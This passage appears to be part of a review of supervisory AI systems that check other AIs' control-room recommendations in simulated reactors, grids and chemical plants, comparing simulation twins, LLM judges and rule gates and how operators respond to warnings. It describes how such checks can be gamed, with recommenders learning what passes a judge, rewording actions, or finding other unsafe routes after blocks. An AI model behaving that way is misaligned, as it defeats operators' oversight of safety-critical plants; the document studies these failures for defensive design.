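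The team then tested NAMAC on 46 pump failures of varying speed and severity. NAMAC's predictions of what its advice would do met the accuracy requirement in 96% of cases. The discrepancy exceeded 10% in three cases, all involving a pump that lost all its torque within 10 seconds. The checker therefore responded to the kind of fault that NAMAC predicted worst. But the study doesn't report how many of the 46 recommendations were harmful, so it gives neither coverage nor a false-alarm rate.

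NAMAC predicted the scores of its recommended actions less well, with only 67% meeting the requirement. Much of the error came from the scoring bands for power. If power is predicted to vary by 9.9% and actually varies by 10.1%, the score drops from 5 points to 1, even though the prediction was almost perfect. Widening the bands cut the average error in the power score from 1.07 to 0.004. This is a reason to show the operator the margin itself, which changes gradually, instead of the points.

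The timing of the check matters too. In the 2020 scenario, the fuel temperature would have peaked 53.5 seconds after the fault if nobody had acted. The first check in the 2021 demonstration came 90 seconds after the fault, which would have been too late for a failure that fast. The procedure in Lin's slides has a check after 40 seconds and then every 50 seconds. It also calls for a shutdown only if the fuel is hotter than the highest predicted temperature and the gap exceeds the limit. This avoids shutting down a reactor for running cool, but it ignores a large error in the safe direction, which would also be a reason to distrust the twin.

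The checker has more authority in the tests than in the descriptions. The 2020 study describes a checker that alerts the operator and recommends a shutdown. In the simulations, no operator took part, and the shutdown command went straight to the simulated reactor, more like a command from a protection system.

### A GPT version in 2024

*Using Generative AI to implement the discrepancy checker*, a 2024 conference paper from Idaho National Laboratory, explored whether a language model could do the checker's job. The researchers wrote a small file of checking rules and background on NAMAC and tried two ways of giving this material to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, general-purpose models from OpenAI. One was fine-tuning, which means further training on examples, and the other was retrieving relevant passages from the file each time the model answered. The model was supposed to alert the operator to situations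 outside NAMAC's scope and answer questions as a chatbot.

The tests covered reasoning, comprehension and finding information. The researchers called the work preliminary and warned that such a checker would need extensive offline and online testing and reliability analysis, because a reactor accident could be serious and the models are opaque. Both models are now several generations old, so the study is mainly of historical interest.

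The original check is a subtraction and a comparison with a limit, which ordinary software does reliably. A language model might explain a mismatch or help the operator find the right procedure, but it could also misapply the rule, so it would make more sense to leave the calculation to ordinary code and let the model explain the result.

### A runtime shield on a simulated grid

*Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation*, the April 2026 preprint on an automatic filter, tested a check before the action. The shield blocks a learned agent's action if the one-step simulation puts any line above a set share of its limit. The margin is

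margin = 1 − loading of the most heavily loaded line

so a line at 85% of its limit leaves a margin of 0.15. The main text sets the threshold at 100% and replaces a blocked action with the nearest safe one. The appendix gives 98% and replaces it with no action, which makes it unclear exactly which shield produced the results.

In the hardest test, a small grid lost a line at the start of each run. Runs lasted at most 200 steps, and the figures are averages over 20 runs.

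| Controller | Steps survived | Peak line loading | Actions blocked per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain agent | 50 | 121% | 0 |
| Plain agent with shield | 158 | 114% | 23.6 |
| Two-level agent with shield | 200 | 85% | 0.25 |

The shield tripled the plain agent's survival time, but it didn't prevent overloads, since peak loading still averaged 114%. This is possibly because blocking a bad action can't relieve an overload that the lost line has already caused. According to the appendix, the agent could only do nothing or disconnect a line. Much of the benefit may therefore have come from stopping the agent from disconnecting more lines on a grid that had already lost one.

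The two-level agent, which chooses from broader switching plans, did best, but the shield blocked only one of its actions every four runs, so most of its success probably came from the agent itself. The table has no results for a two-level agent without a shield, so this remains uncertain. On a larger grid without forced outages, the plain agent survived all 200 steps with no shield, so only the small-grid results are evidence that the shield helps a grid survive.

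### If the shield warned an operator

If the same calculation produced a warning and left the decision to the operator, the number of warnings would depend mostly on the quality of the recommender. If a step is five minutes, as in the 2021 competition, the plain agent would trigger a warning about every 33 minutes during the outage test. The two-level agent would trigger one in nearly three days. On the larger grid, the version that combined a two-level agent with a safety filter had 12.4 blocked actions per run, or about one every 80 minutes. The study doesn't report how many of the blocked actions would really have caused damage, so these figures aren't false-alarm rates.

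The operator could overrule a warning for a good reason, which an automatic shield with a fixed threshold can't do, for instance because an overhead line can stand 102% for twenty minutes on a cold day. But the survival figures in the table assume that every block takes effect, so they wouldn't apply to a control room where the operator might miss a warning or disagree with it.

A warning also doesn't give the operator another action to take. The shield supplies one automatically, even if it is only to do nothing, which can be the wrong choice on an overloaded grid. A supervisory AI would be more useful if it showed the margin for the proposal next to the margins for doing nothing and perhaps one or two alternatives.

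### What the simulation can get wrong

The reactor and grid tests make the method look better than it would in real use, because the model making the predictions closely matched the simulated system. Lin and colleagues used the same simulator, GOTHIC, to train NAMAC's networks and to simulate the reactor, so that errors in the simulator wouldn't affect the results. The discrepancies of under 1% therefore leave out any difference between GOTHIC and a real reactor. The grid shield also looked ahead with the simulator's own model. According to the preprint, a real grid would need fast, reliable substitutes or cautious approximations.

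Better tuning doesn't necessarily reduce a model's error in unfamiliar conditions. When the NAMAC team tuned its prognosis network with an automatic search, the error in fuel temperature fell from 1.70 to 1.18 °C on familiar scenarios but rose from 4.43 to 6.95 °C on a set with different pump ramp times. A sensible precaution is to require a margin larger than the twin's usual error in similar conditions. For a real plant, the comparisons made after each action would gradually show how large that error is.

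An accurate model still gives wrong answers if it starts from the wrong state. In the 2021 study, adding 0.1% random noise (less than half a degree) to the temperature of the sodium leaving the core raised the diagnosis twin's typical error from about 1.4 to 14 °C on its training scenarios. The prognosis twin needed recent readings too: its typical error was about 3 °C with five seconds of past readings and 47 °C with none, so it would be unreliable just after a restart or a lost data connection. If the recommender and the twin share a faulty meter, both can be wrong, as with line B.

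The twin also has to predict how the fault will develop. NAMAC's tests assumed the failing pump's final torque and when it would reach it, although the diagnosis twin was eventually supposed to estimate both. In one example the pump lost torque faster than assumed. A real operator would face the same uncertainty, and a single predicted curve would not show it. Running the twin with a mild, a likely and a severe version of the fault would show whether the advice works in all three.

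A short horizon can make a harmful action look safe. The grid shield simulates only one step ahead, so it would pass a switching action that causes an overload at the evening peak. The preprint suggests simulating several steps in future work, but a longer simulation depends more on forecasts, so its later hours are less reliable. A simulation can also miss harm that doesn't show up in the readings the twin tracks. The first version of NAMAC considered only fuel temperature and recommended 150% pump speed. The 2021 study added pump strain to the scoring because running a pump far from its best operating point wears it out and can make it fail early.

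Finally, the supervisory AI has to give its verdict before the operator acts. The NAMAC tests avoided this problem by pausing the simulated reactor during the calculations, but a real reactor can't be paused. For a grid with 200 lines, simulating one hour in five-minute steps, with every line intact and then with each one removed, takes 2,412 power-flow calculations. Doing it both with and without the action takes 4,824. At a hundredth of a second each, that is about 48 seconds on one processor, which is acceptable for checking the one action the recommender has chosen but too slow for searching through thousands. NAMAC saves time by replacing the physics simulation with trained networks, but these are least reliable in unfamiliar situations, when an operator most needs the check.

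## Checking with a second language model or with fixed rules

A supervisory AI can also check a proposal from its description, without simulating it on a model of the plant. It can be a language model that reads the proposal alongside the alarms and procedures, or ordinary software that compares the proposal with a list of rules. In the example of the overloaded line A, a language model might have flagged that line B was already at 87% and raised the question of where the power would go. A rule might have blocked the switching until someone confirmed the reading on line B. But neither would have calculated that B would reach 104%.

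### How a language model reviews a proposal

The reviewer, or *LLM judge*, is a second call to a language model, with instructions to assess a proposal instead of writing one. *OperAItor*, the benchmark built on a simulated chemical plant, includes a typical judge. It receives the proposed commands, the current state of the plant, the suspected faults, a short plan for dealing with them, background on the equipment, and the permitted range of each command. Its written criteria ask whether the action

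- addresses the suspected fault,
- moves the controls in the right direction,
- avoids pushing the plant towards a limit at which the protection system acts, and
- is in proportion to the problem.

The judge's verdict has five fields: the decision to accept or reject, its confidence, a reason, the risks identified, and a suggested change. A rejection goes back to the recommender as feedback, and the recommender can try again up to three times. If the judge rejects all four proposals, the plant gets no new command, and its ordinary controls and protection system keep running.

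In a control room, the operator would receive the verdict and would probably find the reason and the risks more useful than a bare "reject". A language model can also use information that no simulation takes in, such as a shift note about a valve that sticks.

But the judge depends on the description it receives. Most runs in *OperAItor* used a simple program to diagnose the fault, and in six of the 20 scenarios its first diagnosis was wrong. A judge that relies on that diagnosis will check whether the action suits a fault the plant doesn't have.

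A well-written proposal can also get a good review without being workable. In *EngiAgent*, Zhou, Zou and colleagues (2026) gave several AI systems 53 open-ended engineering problems, including power dispatch and drone control. They compared text-based scores for the quality of the reasoning with a feasibility check, in which the numbers were tested against the constraints and human experts confirmed the result. One system, running on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, averaged 6.6 out of 10 for its text but produced no feasible solutions. EngiAgent, the researchers' own system, averaged only slightly more on the same model, 6.9, but produced feasible solutions to 51% of the problems.

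### What fixed rules check

Misra, Vyas and colleagues (2026), in *ADMITBench*, describe a rule-based alternative for advice that language models give in industrial plants. The recommender has to submit a structured record with its proposal, listing the evidence it used, the checks it made, its confidence and how to reverse the action. Software then puts the record through a series of gates, which *OperAItor* calls ADMIT:

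| Gate | What the software checks |
|---|---|
| T0: record | The record is complete and its references are valid |
| T1: evidence | The cited readings exist, are current and support the action |
| T2: hazard | The record identifies the danger that the action addresses |
| T3: permission | The recommender's authority, the plant's operating mode, the required procedure steps, and whether the action is reversible |
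| T4: consequences | A simulation or rule predicts no unacceptable effect |

In *OperAItor*, a change to a control target passes T3 only if the record shows that the control loop is in automatic operation and that its measurement has been verified. The rules allow no such changes after an emergency stop. Opening the reactor's blowdown valve, which releases gas quickly, requires a recovery plan and pressure readings as evidence. The evidence must come from a log that the software fills with measurements and alarms, not from the language model's own diagnosis.

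A proposal that fails any gate from T0 to T4 is out, however good the rest of it is. Only proposals that pass get a score, which ranks them:

score = 0.15 × evidence + 0.15 × hazard + 0.20 × permission + 0.30 × consequences + 0.20 × usefulness

The gates prevent a proposal that exceeds the recommender's authority from being scored. Without them, such a proposal could score 0 for permission and 1 for everything else, and its total of 0.80 would beat a permitted action at 0.75.

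Misra and colleagues also treat "verify", "hold" and "escalate" as proper recommendations when the evidence is poor or the recommender lacks authority. A recommender that can't identify the cause of a fault can therefore still pass by advising the operator to wait and check a sensor. Its authority can shrink when the evidence gets worse, but it can't grow merely because the recommender's output describes the situation as requiring more authority.

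Rules give the same verdict every time they get the same record, so engineers can replay and audit them. But people write the rules for each plant, and Misra and colleagues warn that an incomplete procedure or a wrong limit can produce misleading verdicts. Gates T0 to T3 also don't predict what an action will do, so a proposal can pass all of them and still harm the plant.

Two rule-based systems for business software handle cases that don't fit a simple pass or fail. *VeriWeave Govern* (2026) allows an action, denies it or sends it for review. Any rule that denies an action overrides the rules that allow it, and the action goes to review if evidence is missing or no rule covers it. A supervisory AI could use the review outcome to tell the operator that the rules don't settle the case. *Runtime Control for AI Agents* (2026) treats such uncertainty more strictly when an action is irreversible,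 and it decides again whenever a recorded input changes. On a grid, this would cancel an approval given at 14:00 if another line tripped at 14:02.

*No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (2026) proves the limit stated in its title, but also shows that a gatekeeper can still be useful. It needs a list it can check that includes every plan it must allow and excludes every plan it must refuse. Other plans may be on the list or not. In a control room, the plans it must allow might include starting a standby pump when the main one fails. The rules can then be cautious about unusual actions, though this will cause some false alarms.

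Language models can't yet write the rules reliably. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviews 38 studies of how to specify and enforce safe plans. On one benchmark, only 25–34% of the models' translations from plain language into a formal planning language had the right meaning. A plant that used a language model to turn its operating procedures into rules would need engineers to check each rule.

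### Twenty faults in a simulated plant

*OperAItor* tested both methods against simulation on the same faults. The plant turns isopropanol into acetone in a reactor and purifies the product in a distillation column. Its protection system has eleven automatic interlocks, six of which stop the plant. The interlocks use the true state of the simulated plant, so a faulty sensor can't give them a wrong reading.

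Ten scenarios have a single fault, such as a failed pump, a leaking drum or a pressure sensor that reads low. The other ten combine two or three. The figure to beat is the 18 plant stops that occur without an AI agent. The recommender is a language model that can change control targets, reduce the feed, start a standby pump, operate some auxiliary equipment or do nothing. The researchers compared five ways of validating its proposals:

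- no check, beyond confirming that the command is a valid one
- an LLM judge, using the same model as the recommender
- a digital twin, which simulates the next 30 minutes and looks for a full recovery or, failing that, an improvement on doing nothing
- the ADMIT rules, gates T0 to T3
- the same rules plus a 30-minute simulation, gates T0 to T4

They ran every combination with OpenAI's GPT-5 nano and three open models, Qwen3 8B, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.2 3B. The open models' names end with their size in billions of parameters. In these 400 runs, the recommender made one decision when a fault appeared and another only if a serious new alarm or pump failure followed. In 100 further runs, GPT-5 nano could decide again every five minutes while the fault lasted. The table shows plant stops out of 20 runs, with the average time per decision in brackets.

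| Recommender | No check | LLM judge | Digital twin | Rules | Rules and simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano, repeated decisions | 9 (21 s) | 11 (29 s) | 5 (167 s) | 5 (42 s) | 6 (143 s) |
| GPT-5 nano | 7 (8 s) | 6 (20 s) | 7 (118 s) | 5 (28 s) | 7 (99 s) |
| Qwen3 8B | 7 (66 s) | 7 (96 s) | 7 (336 s) | 8 (219 s) | 7 (398 s) |
| Mistral 7B | 7 (76 s) | 7 (66 s) | 7 (405 s) | 7 (196 s) | 7 (361 s) |
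| Llama 3.2 3B | 13 (138 s) | 15 (164 s) | 12 (109 s) | 7 (90 s) | 9 (191 s) |

The choice of check had the largest effect on Llama, the smallest model. The rules cut its plant stops from 13 to 7, while the judge raised them to 15. For the other models, the choice of check made little difference when the recommender decided only once or twice. Mistral had seven stops whatever the check, and Qwen3 had one more with the rules than without.

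Seven scenarios, involving lost condenser cooling or a leaking drum, were too hard for most combinations, and they probably account for most of the sevens in the table. A separate analysis of the four with lost cooling found that none of the single actions tested would have kept the plant within its limits. Better checking can't turn those into recoveries, so the experiment could show only a small benefit from adding a check to a reasonably capable recommender.

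Checks mattered more when GPT-5 nano could keep intervening. In one scenario, a valve that vents hydrogen gradually lost capacity. Both with no check and with the judge, the recommender repeatedly cut the feed and changed the pressure target. The plant kept running through the fault, but then stopped because the level in a distillation-section drum fell too low. The action selected by the twin kept the plant running. In another scenario, with no check, the recommender lowered the target level of a drum that was already leaking. The plant stopped after about 23 minutes, compared with 46 if nobody had acted.

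### What the checks rejected, and why the rules helped Llama

Much of Llama's improvement probably came from acting where it had previously done nothing, rather than from having harmful actions blocked. In the four scenarios where a single pump failed, Llama issued no command when unchecked, but started the standby pump within two and a half minutes with the rules in place. That probably explains four of the six stops avoided. *OperAItor* suggests that filling in the record and getting specific feedback may have guided the small model to a usable command.

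This kind of benefit comes from helping the recommender write a proposal, so a supervisory AI that only reads finished proposals and warns the operator wouldn't provide it. A control room could still get it by making the recommender complete such a record.

The reasons for rejection also matter for a version that reports to an operator. The rules mostly rejected incomplete records, such as those missing a procedure step or citing evidence that wasn't in the log. An operator would probably see many of these rejections as false alarms, so it would be better to send them back to the recommender. The twin mostly rejected actions that would not fully restore the plant within 30 minutes. When GPT-5 nano made repeated decisions, the twin accepted the first proposal only 3% of the time. At that rate, nearly every recommendation would reach the operator with a warning.

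Adding a simulation to the rules increased the number of stops with both GPT-5 nano and Llama. This may be because gate T4 applies fixed limits, so it rejects every action when none can keep the plant within them. After four rejections, the plant gets no help, whereas the twin on its own can choose the best available improvement.

A smaller test comes closest to measuring coverage and false alarms. Its designers wrote one rule-breaking proposal for each of 20 scenarios, and the gates blocked 12. Of those 12, four tried to bypass a protective function, six lacked the required evidence and two skipped procedure steps. The gates also admitted all 20 of the best available recommendations, which included escalating to a person when no action would work. Coverage was therefore 60% with no false alarms, but the test measured whether proposals broke the rules, not whether they would have harmed the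 plant.

### How far the results apply to a control room

In these runs, accepted actions went straight to the plant without a person's approval, so the experiment tested automatic filters. An operator might have started the standby pump when Llama proposed nothing, or followed a bad proposal despite a warning.

Each combination of model, check and scenario ran only once, so luck could explain some of the differences. Suppose the check has no effect and each changed result is equally likely to be better or worse. Llama's two extra stops with the judge would then both go the same way half the time. Its six fewer stops with the rules would all go the same way about once in 32 times, assuming no other scenario changed. However, that difference is the largest of 20 such comparisons in the table, which makes it less convincing than it would be alone. The quick pump starts are better evidence that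 the rules changed Llama's behaviour.

As in the NAMAC tests, the researchers paused the plant while the AIs worked. The plant stops about seven minutes after the reflux pump fails. Qwen3 with the rules and simulation took 6.6 minutes per decision on average, which would have left an operator a few seconds to read the verdict. The judge looks better on speed, since it added only about 12 seconds to GPT-5 nano's decisions.

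As in the reactor and grid tests, the twin had an unfair advantage, here because it was a perfect copy of the simulated plant and its current state. The judge may have been at a disadvantage because it was a second call to the same model and could repeat the recommender's mistake. The models also date from 2023 to 2025, and all are small. A larger judge might do better, but in a side experiment both GPT-5 nano and the larger GPT-5 mini kept proposing more reflux, which draws liquid from the drum, while the drum was emptying, even when they were given the relevant readings.

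The setups may also have differed in more than their checks, since the runs with the ADMIT rules used a language model for planning and the others may not have. Misra and colleagues include both researchers who wrote *OperAItor*, so the same result from another team would strengthen the case for the rules.

### Why repeated retries weaken a check

Sending a rejected proposal back is sensible if the record only lacks a citation. It is riskier when the recommender keeps proposing new actions, because every attempt gives the check another chance to miss something. If every proposal is harmful and the supervisory AI catches each one with probability *c*, independently of the others, the chance that at least one gets through in *n* attempts is

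1 − cⁿ

With 80% coverage, that is 20% for one attempt and 59% for four.

Retries also help sound proposals get through. Suppose half of the proposals are sound and the false-alarm rate is 5%. Allowing four attempts instead of one raises the chance of ending up with a harmful proposal from 10% to 17%, and the chance of ending up with a sound one from 48% to 80%. Retries are worthwhile when a good action exists and the recommender can find it. They do the most damage in cases like the condenser failures, where every new attempt may be another bad one.

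In practice the attempts aren't independent, because the recommender gets feedback. The recommender may use it to improve the action, or may just learn what passes the check. A judge that rejects a sudden change might accept the same change once the recommender describes it as gradual.

The verifier in EngiAgent makes the problem worse because its instructions lower its standards after repeated failures. The verifier is a language model that checks whether another model's program faithfully represents an engineering problem. It starts with a principle of "Default Trust", under which it should pass a program unless it finds a catastrophic error, such as minimising something that should be maximised. After more than five failures in a row, it should be more lenient, and after more than eight, it should reject only fundamental errors. The instructions also treat the removal of strict constraints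 as desirable if they made the engineering problem impossible to solve.

Zhou and colleagues relaxed the verifier's standards to prevent endless debugging, and their results show no obvious harm. With GPT-4o, EngiAgent produced numerical answers to 66% of the problems and feasible ones to 64%, so nearly all of its answers were feasible. Feasibility fell sharply when they removed the verifier. But they didn't test a verifier with constant standards, so the effect of relaxing them is unknown.

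In a control room, the same policy would make the supervisory AI apply its weakest criteria when the recommender had failed most often. The operator would see an ordinary pass, with no sign that it came on the tenth attempt under weaker criteria. Several rejections in a row may mean that there is no good action to find, so a late pass deserves less trust than an early one. At a minimum, the operator should see how many attempts the recommender made.

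A better policy is to stop after a fixed number of attempts and report that no proposal passed. Afoud and Wu (2026), in *VReAct*, build this into an agent that answers questions by looking up several linked facts. They separate *gates*, which are ordinary code, from LLM judges, and run the gates first. Agents without these checks answered none of their questions, and every run continued until it hit a step or token limit. A version with checks but no separate planner answered eight of ten questions and declined the other two. The gates made eight of the nine corrections observed. This was a pilot of 47 runs with a small model, and the judge was again the same model it checked, but the results are further evidence for using code for any check that code can perform.

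When an agent automatically retries after a blocked action, it can also try a different harmful one. In their review, Dantas and colleagues describe a study of agents that carry out transactions with software tools. The system blocked 94% of unsafe actions, yet in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes. The review calls this the *verifier tax*. The evidence for it comes from one study outside industrial control, and the reviewers give most of the field's main claims their lowest certainty rating. But the same thing could happen in a control room if the recommender goes through several rejected proposals before the operator sees any of them.

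### Letting language models overrule an alarm

A language model can also review the alarms raised by a numerical check. *AIVV* (Kwon, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) does this for a simulated underwater vehicle. A detector predicts the vehicle's heading and raises an alarm when the sensor reading differs from the prediction by more than a set amount. Three different language models, each with its own role and written requirements, then vote on whether the fault is real. The system doesn't assess recommendations, but a supervisory AI could review warnings from a digital twin in the same way.

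The vote is meant to reduce false alarms so that the detector can be sensitive enough to notice a slowly drifting sensor. But it can't find faults that the detector missed, and it may dismiss real ones. If the detector catches 95% of faults and the models uphold 90% of those alarms, the combined system catches about 86% of faults. If each of the three models wrongly dismissed 20% of real faults, a two-out-of-three vote would dismiss about 10% if their mistakes were independent, but still 20% if they all made the same mistakes.

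A mistaken vote can also affect later alarms. When the majority classifies an alarm as a nuisance, the system adjusts a copy of the detector, and the copy replaces the original if it no longer flags the reading. If the copy still raises the alarm, the models vote again, and a majority can overrule it. The system could therefore learn to treat a real fault as normal. In a control room, it would be safer to show the operator the alarm with the models' assessment and have engineers approve any change to the detector.

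## How the warning reaches the operator and what the operator does with it

A correct verdict from the supervisory AI protects the plant only if the operator notices it, believes it and can act on it. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) argue that whether a person overseeing any AI catches its errors depends on how detectable the errors are, how capable the person is of identifying them, and whether any available intervention works. A supervisory AI mainly makes errors easier to detect, so it helps less when the operator has no time to look or no better action to take. Gaube and colleagues warn that poorly designed oversight can leave people responsible for preventing harm without the means to do it.

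### What the report contains

In the example of the overloaded line A, the supervisory AI could report its finding in at least four forms:

| Form | What the operator reads |
|---|---|
| Flag | Check this recommendation |
| Probability | 70% chance that this action breaks a limit |
| Reason | Line B would rise from 87% to 104% |
| Alternative | Cutting wind output by 40 MW would leave A at 98% and B at 77% |

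The flag is the quickest to read, but the operator has to redo much of the analysis to find out whether it is right. A probability helps the operator decide how much effort to put into checking, provided it matches how often such warnings turn out to be true. The reason gives the operator something specific to check, here the loading of line B. The alternative is the most useful if it is sound, but it makes the supervisory AI a second recommender, whose proposal also needs checking.

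Giving reasons with advice doesn't reliably improve decisions. *Does More Advice Help?* (Lu, Wang and Yin, 2024) cites a meta-analysis in which people given an AI's advice with explanations decided no better than people given the advice alone. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026), a position paper, cites studies in which people took fluent writing or the presence of citations as a sign of accuracy. A short reason with a number, such as "line B at 104%", is therefore probably safer than a well-written paragraph, because the operator can check the number against another screen.

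### When it appears, and what silence means

The supervisory AI can report on every recommendation, only when it finds a problem, or only when the operator asks. Reporting only problems keeps the screen uncluttered, but the operator then has to interpret silence. Silence may mean that the AI checked the proposal and found nothing wrong, but it may also mean that the simulation hasn't finished, a data link is down, or the situation is too unfamiliar for the AI to judge. An operator should be much more careful in the last three cases, so the display needs to distinguish them from the first, for instance with a small status line that reads "checked at 14:02, no limit broken" or "not checked".

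The order in which the operator sees information also matters. Mitchell and colleagues describe *anchoring*, which makes people more likely to agree with an AI's decision if they see it before forming their own. A control room could reduce this by having the operator study the overload first, then look at the recommendation, and note a provisional decision before opening the supervisory AI's report. This takes time, so it would be a bad way to deliver an urgent warning and might suit the evening planning session better than a fault in progress. The supervisory AI's report can also act as an anchor, since an operator who sees a red flag first may judge a sound recommendation too harshly.

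### GridOptions: several options and no verdict

TenneT's GridOptions avoids the accept-or-reject question. Leyli-abadi and colleagues describe it as a use of *evaluative AI*, an approach that gives the operator evidence for and against a range of options. Its search method looks for plans that do well on several objectives and also differ from one another, so that the operator gets a real choice. Applied to line A, the display might look like this:

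| Option | For | Against |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | No switching, no cost | A stays at 108% |
| Open the coupler | A falls to 91%, no compensation to pay | B rises to 104% |
| Cut wind output by 40 MW | A falls to 98%, B to 77% | Compensation, and a lengthy call to the producer |

No row is marked as the answer, so an operator can't simply click "accept". The overload on B appears as an ordinary disadvantage of one option, so the idea of a false alarm is less relevant. Leyli-abadi and colleagues argue that this format uses the operator's expertise and reduces both over-reliance and under-reliance on AI. Their argument is plausible, but they don't report measurements of either kind of reliance.

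The main drawback of a table of trade-offs is the time it takes to read. That matters little in GridOptions' evening planning sessions, but a table would have been little help in NAMAC's simulated pump failure, where less than a minute remained before the fuel reached its peak temperature. A supervisory AI could use both formats, giving a single warning when time is short and a comparison when there is time to read it.

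### Why most warnings can be false

Even an accurate supervisory AI can produce mostly false warnings if harmful recommendations are rare. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 recommendations are harmful, coverage is 80% and the false-alarm rate is 5%. The supervisory AI flags 16 of the 20 harmful recommendations and 49 of the 980 sound ones. The operator sees 65 warnings, and only 16 of them, about 25%, are right. In general, if *b* is the share of recommendations that are harmful, *c* the coverage and *f* the false-alarm rate, then

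share of warnings that are right = cb / (cb + f(1 − b))

A 5% false-alarm rate means that 5% of sound recommendations trigger a warning. An operator could easily mistake it for the share of warnings that are wrong and expect 95% of warnings to be right.

As the recommender improves, a larger share of the warnings are false. If only 2 in 1,000 recommendations are harmful, the same supervisory AI gives about 52 warnings and only 3% of them are right, so the operator has far less reason to believe a warning. To make half of the warnings right in the original example, developers would have to reduce the false-alarm rate from 5% to about 1.6%.

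Of the 935 recommendations that arrive without a warning, four are harmful. That is about 0.4%, compared with 2% before the check, so a recommendation without a warning is less likely to be harmful. But an operator who stops checking these recommendations will have no way to catch the four harmful ones.

Human-factors researchers call the tendency to ignore alarms that are usually false the *cry-wolf effect*. They also distinguish *compliance*, which means acting when an alarm sounds, from *reliance*, which means relaxing when it doesn't. False alarms tend to reduce compliance, while missed problems tend to reduce reliance. In the example, the operator can learn from 49 false alarms but from at most four missed problems.

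An operator who ignores a false warning and carries out the action sees that nothing bad happens, but one who heeds a correct warning never sees the harm it prevented unless someone later simulates the rejected proposal and tells the shift the result. Such follow-up belongs to what Gaube and colleagues call *systemic* oversight, in which people review an AI's performance over a longer period instead of judging single outputs as they arrive.

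Repetition adds to the problem. With one recommendation every five minutes, the 65 warnings would arrive over about three and a half days, or 19 a day, 14 of them false. Mitchell and colleagues describe "approval fatigue" among people who oversee AI agents, who face so many requests for approval that they stop paying close attention. Control-room operators are better trained and have more at stake, but they are unlikely to be immune.

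By the threshold rule for failure predictions, a warning that is right 25% of the time is worth checking whenever missing a harmful action is more than about three times as bad as making a needless check. A check may take a few minutes, while an overload may cause a blackout, so the operator should usually check all 65 warnings. The main difficulty is continuing to check after a run of false warnings.

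Graded warnings would make this easier. Suppose the supervisory AI divides the 65 warnings into 20 strong ones, of which 12 are right, and 45 weak ones, of which four are right. The operator has good reason to stop for a strong warning, which is right 60% of the time, and can give a weak one a quicker look. The supervisory AI catches as many harmful recommendations as before, but the operator learns more from each warning.

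### What people do with a second opinion

Lu and colleagues ran three experiments on how a second opinion changes people's use of an AI's advice. In the first, 428 crowd workers judged whether 20 film reviews were positive or negative. All of them saw the answers of an AI that was right on 15 of the reviews. Three of the four groups also saw another person's answer for every review. Lu and colleagues chose the people who gave these second opinions by how often they agreed with the AI, which was about 77%, 50% or 30% of the time.

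There were only two possible answers, so a second opinion that disagreed worked like a flag on the AI's advice. The agreement rates that Lu and colleagues report can therefore be converted into coverage and false-alarm rates:

| Second opinion | Coverage | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| High agreement with the AI | 40% | 18% |
| Medium agreement | 53% | 49% |
| Low agreement | 73% | 69% |

The checkers in the medium and low groups flagged the AI's correct answers almost as often as its wrong ones, so the experiment is a better guide to the effect of bad warnings than of good ones.

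*Over-reliance*, the share of wrong AI answers that people followed, fell in all three groups. *Under-reliance*, the share of correct AI answers that they rejected, rose in all three. Overall accuracy did not change significantly. With the high-agreement second opinions, over-reliance fell by 12 percentage points and under-reliance rose by 6. Because the AI was right three times out of four, the rise in under-reliance affected more answers than the fall in over-reliance. Per 100 reviews, it means following three fewer wrong answers and rejecting between four and five more correct ones.

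The same changes would be less worthwhile if the first AI were more accurate. If 20 of 1,000 recommendations were harmful, the operator would reject two or three more of those and about 60 more of the sound ones. A supervisory AI with a 5% false-alarm rate should do less harm because it would raise far fewer false objections. But Lu and colleagues also expect a constant second opinion to be more likely to reduce accuracy as the first AI becomes more accurate.

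People distinguished little between good and bad objections. The fitted model implies that a typical participant followed a correct AI answer 87% of the time without a second opinion and 67–73% of the time when the second opinion disagreed. For a wrong answer, disagreement lowered the figure from 79% to 49–59%. Disagreement made people doubt the AI whether its answer was right or wrong, though the effect was somewhat larger when it was wrong.

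The second experiment, with 516 participants, tested whether the source of the second opinion matters. Lu and colleagues told some participants that it came from another crowd worker and others that it came from a different AI, though all the opinions actually came from people. The label made no significant difference overall. The group closest to the control-room design believed that a second AI was giving the opinions and saw it mostly agree with the first. In that group, over-reliance did not fall significantly, under-reliance rose, and accuracy was lower than with no second opinion.

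In the third experiment, 336 people judged the same reviews, and those in two of the three groups could ask for a second opinion. Only 34% of one group and 39% of the other ever did. Those who asked did so only slightly more often when the AI was wrong. In the high-agreement group, for instance, they asked on 51% of wrong answers and 47% of correct ones. Across all participants, having the option raised under-reliance and did not significantly reduce over-reliance.

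The result was better among the 31 people who asked for high-agreement opinions at least once. Lu and colleagues matched them with similar people who had no such option. Over-reliance was 47% among those who asked, compared with 61% in the matched group, and under-reliance did not rise significantly. This exploratory comparison of a small, self-selected group is only weak evidence. It also gives little support for hiding control-room warnings until someone asks for them, since most people never asked. A safer compromise is to show the warning automatically and let the operator choose whether to open the detailed analysis.

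The largest doubt about all three experiments is how hard the participants tried. In the first, the median participant spent 176 seconds on the whole task, or under nine seconds on each review of nearly 300 words. Many probably skimmed the reviews and relied on the advice on the screen. A grid operator who has studied the network for hours has much more knowledge of their own to draw on.

Other evidence suggests that changing how people see AI advice mostly changes how much they follow it. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), which splits an AI's advice into parts, compared four ways of presenting advice from an AI that was right 75% of the time. It found that results differed almost exactly as they would if people had agreed with the AI more often in some conditions than in others, whether or not it was right. Overriding the AI was more than twice as likely to add an error as to correct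 one. Random overrides would have added three errors for each one they corrected, so people were at best a little better than chance at choosing when to override. With an AI that is right 98% of the time, random overrides would add 49 errors for each one they corrected.

### What happens when the AIs agree

A supervisory AI will agree with the recommender most of the time, and the operator may then check less. *More Isn't Always Better* (Tsuchiya and Baba, 2026) provides the most relevant evidence. In its main study, 260 crowd workers in Japan each made 50 predictions about a person's income, whether a defendant would reoffend, or whether someone would want a second date. Participants gave an initial answer, saw advice from one, three or five AIs, each with a written explanation, and then gave a final answer. Every AI was right 70% of the time.

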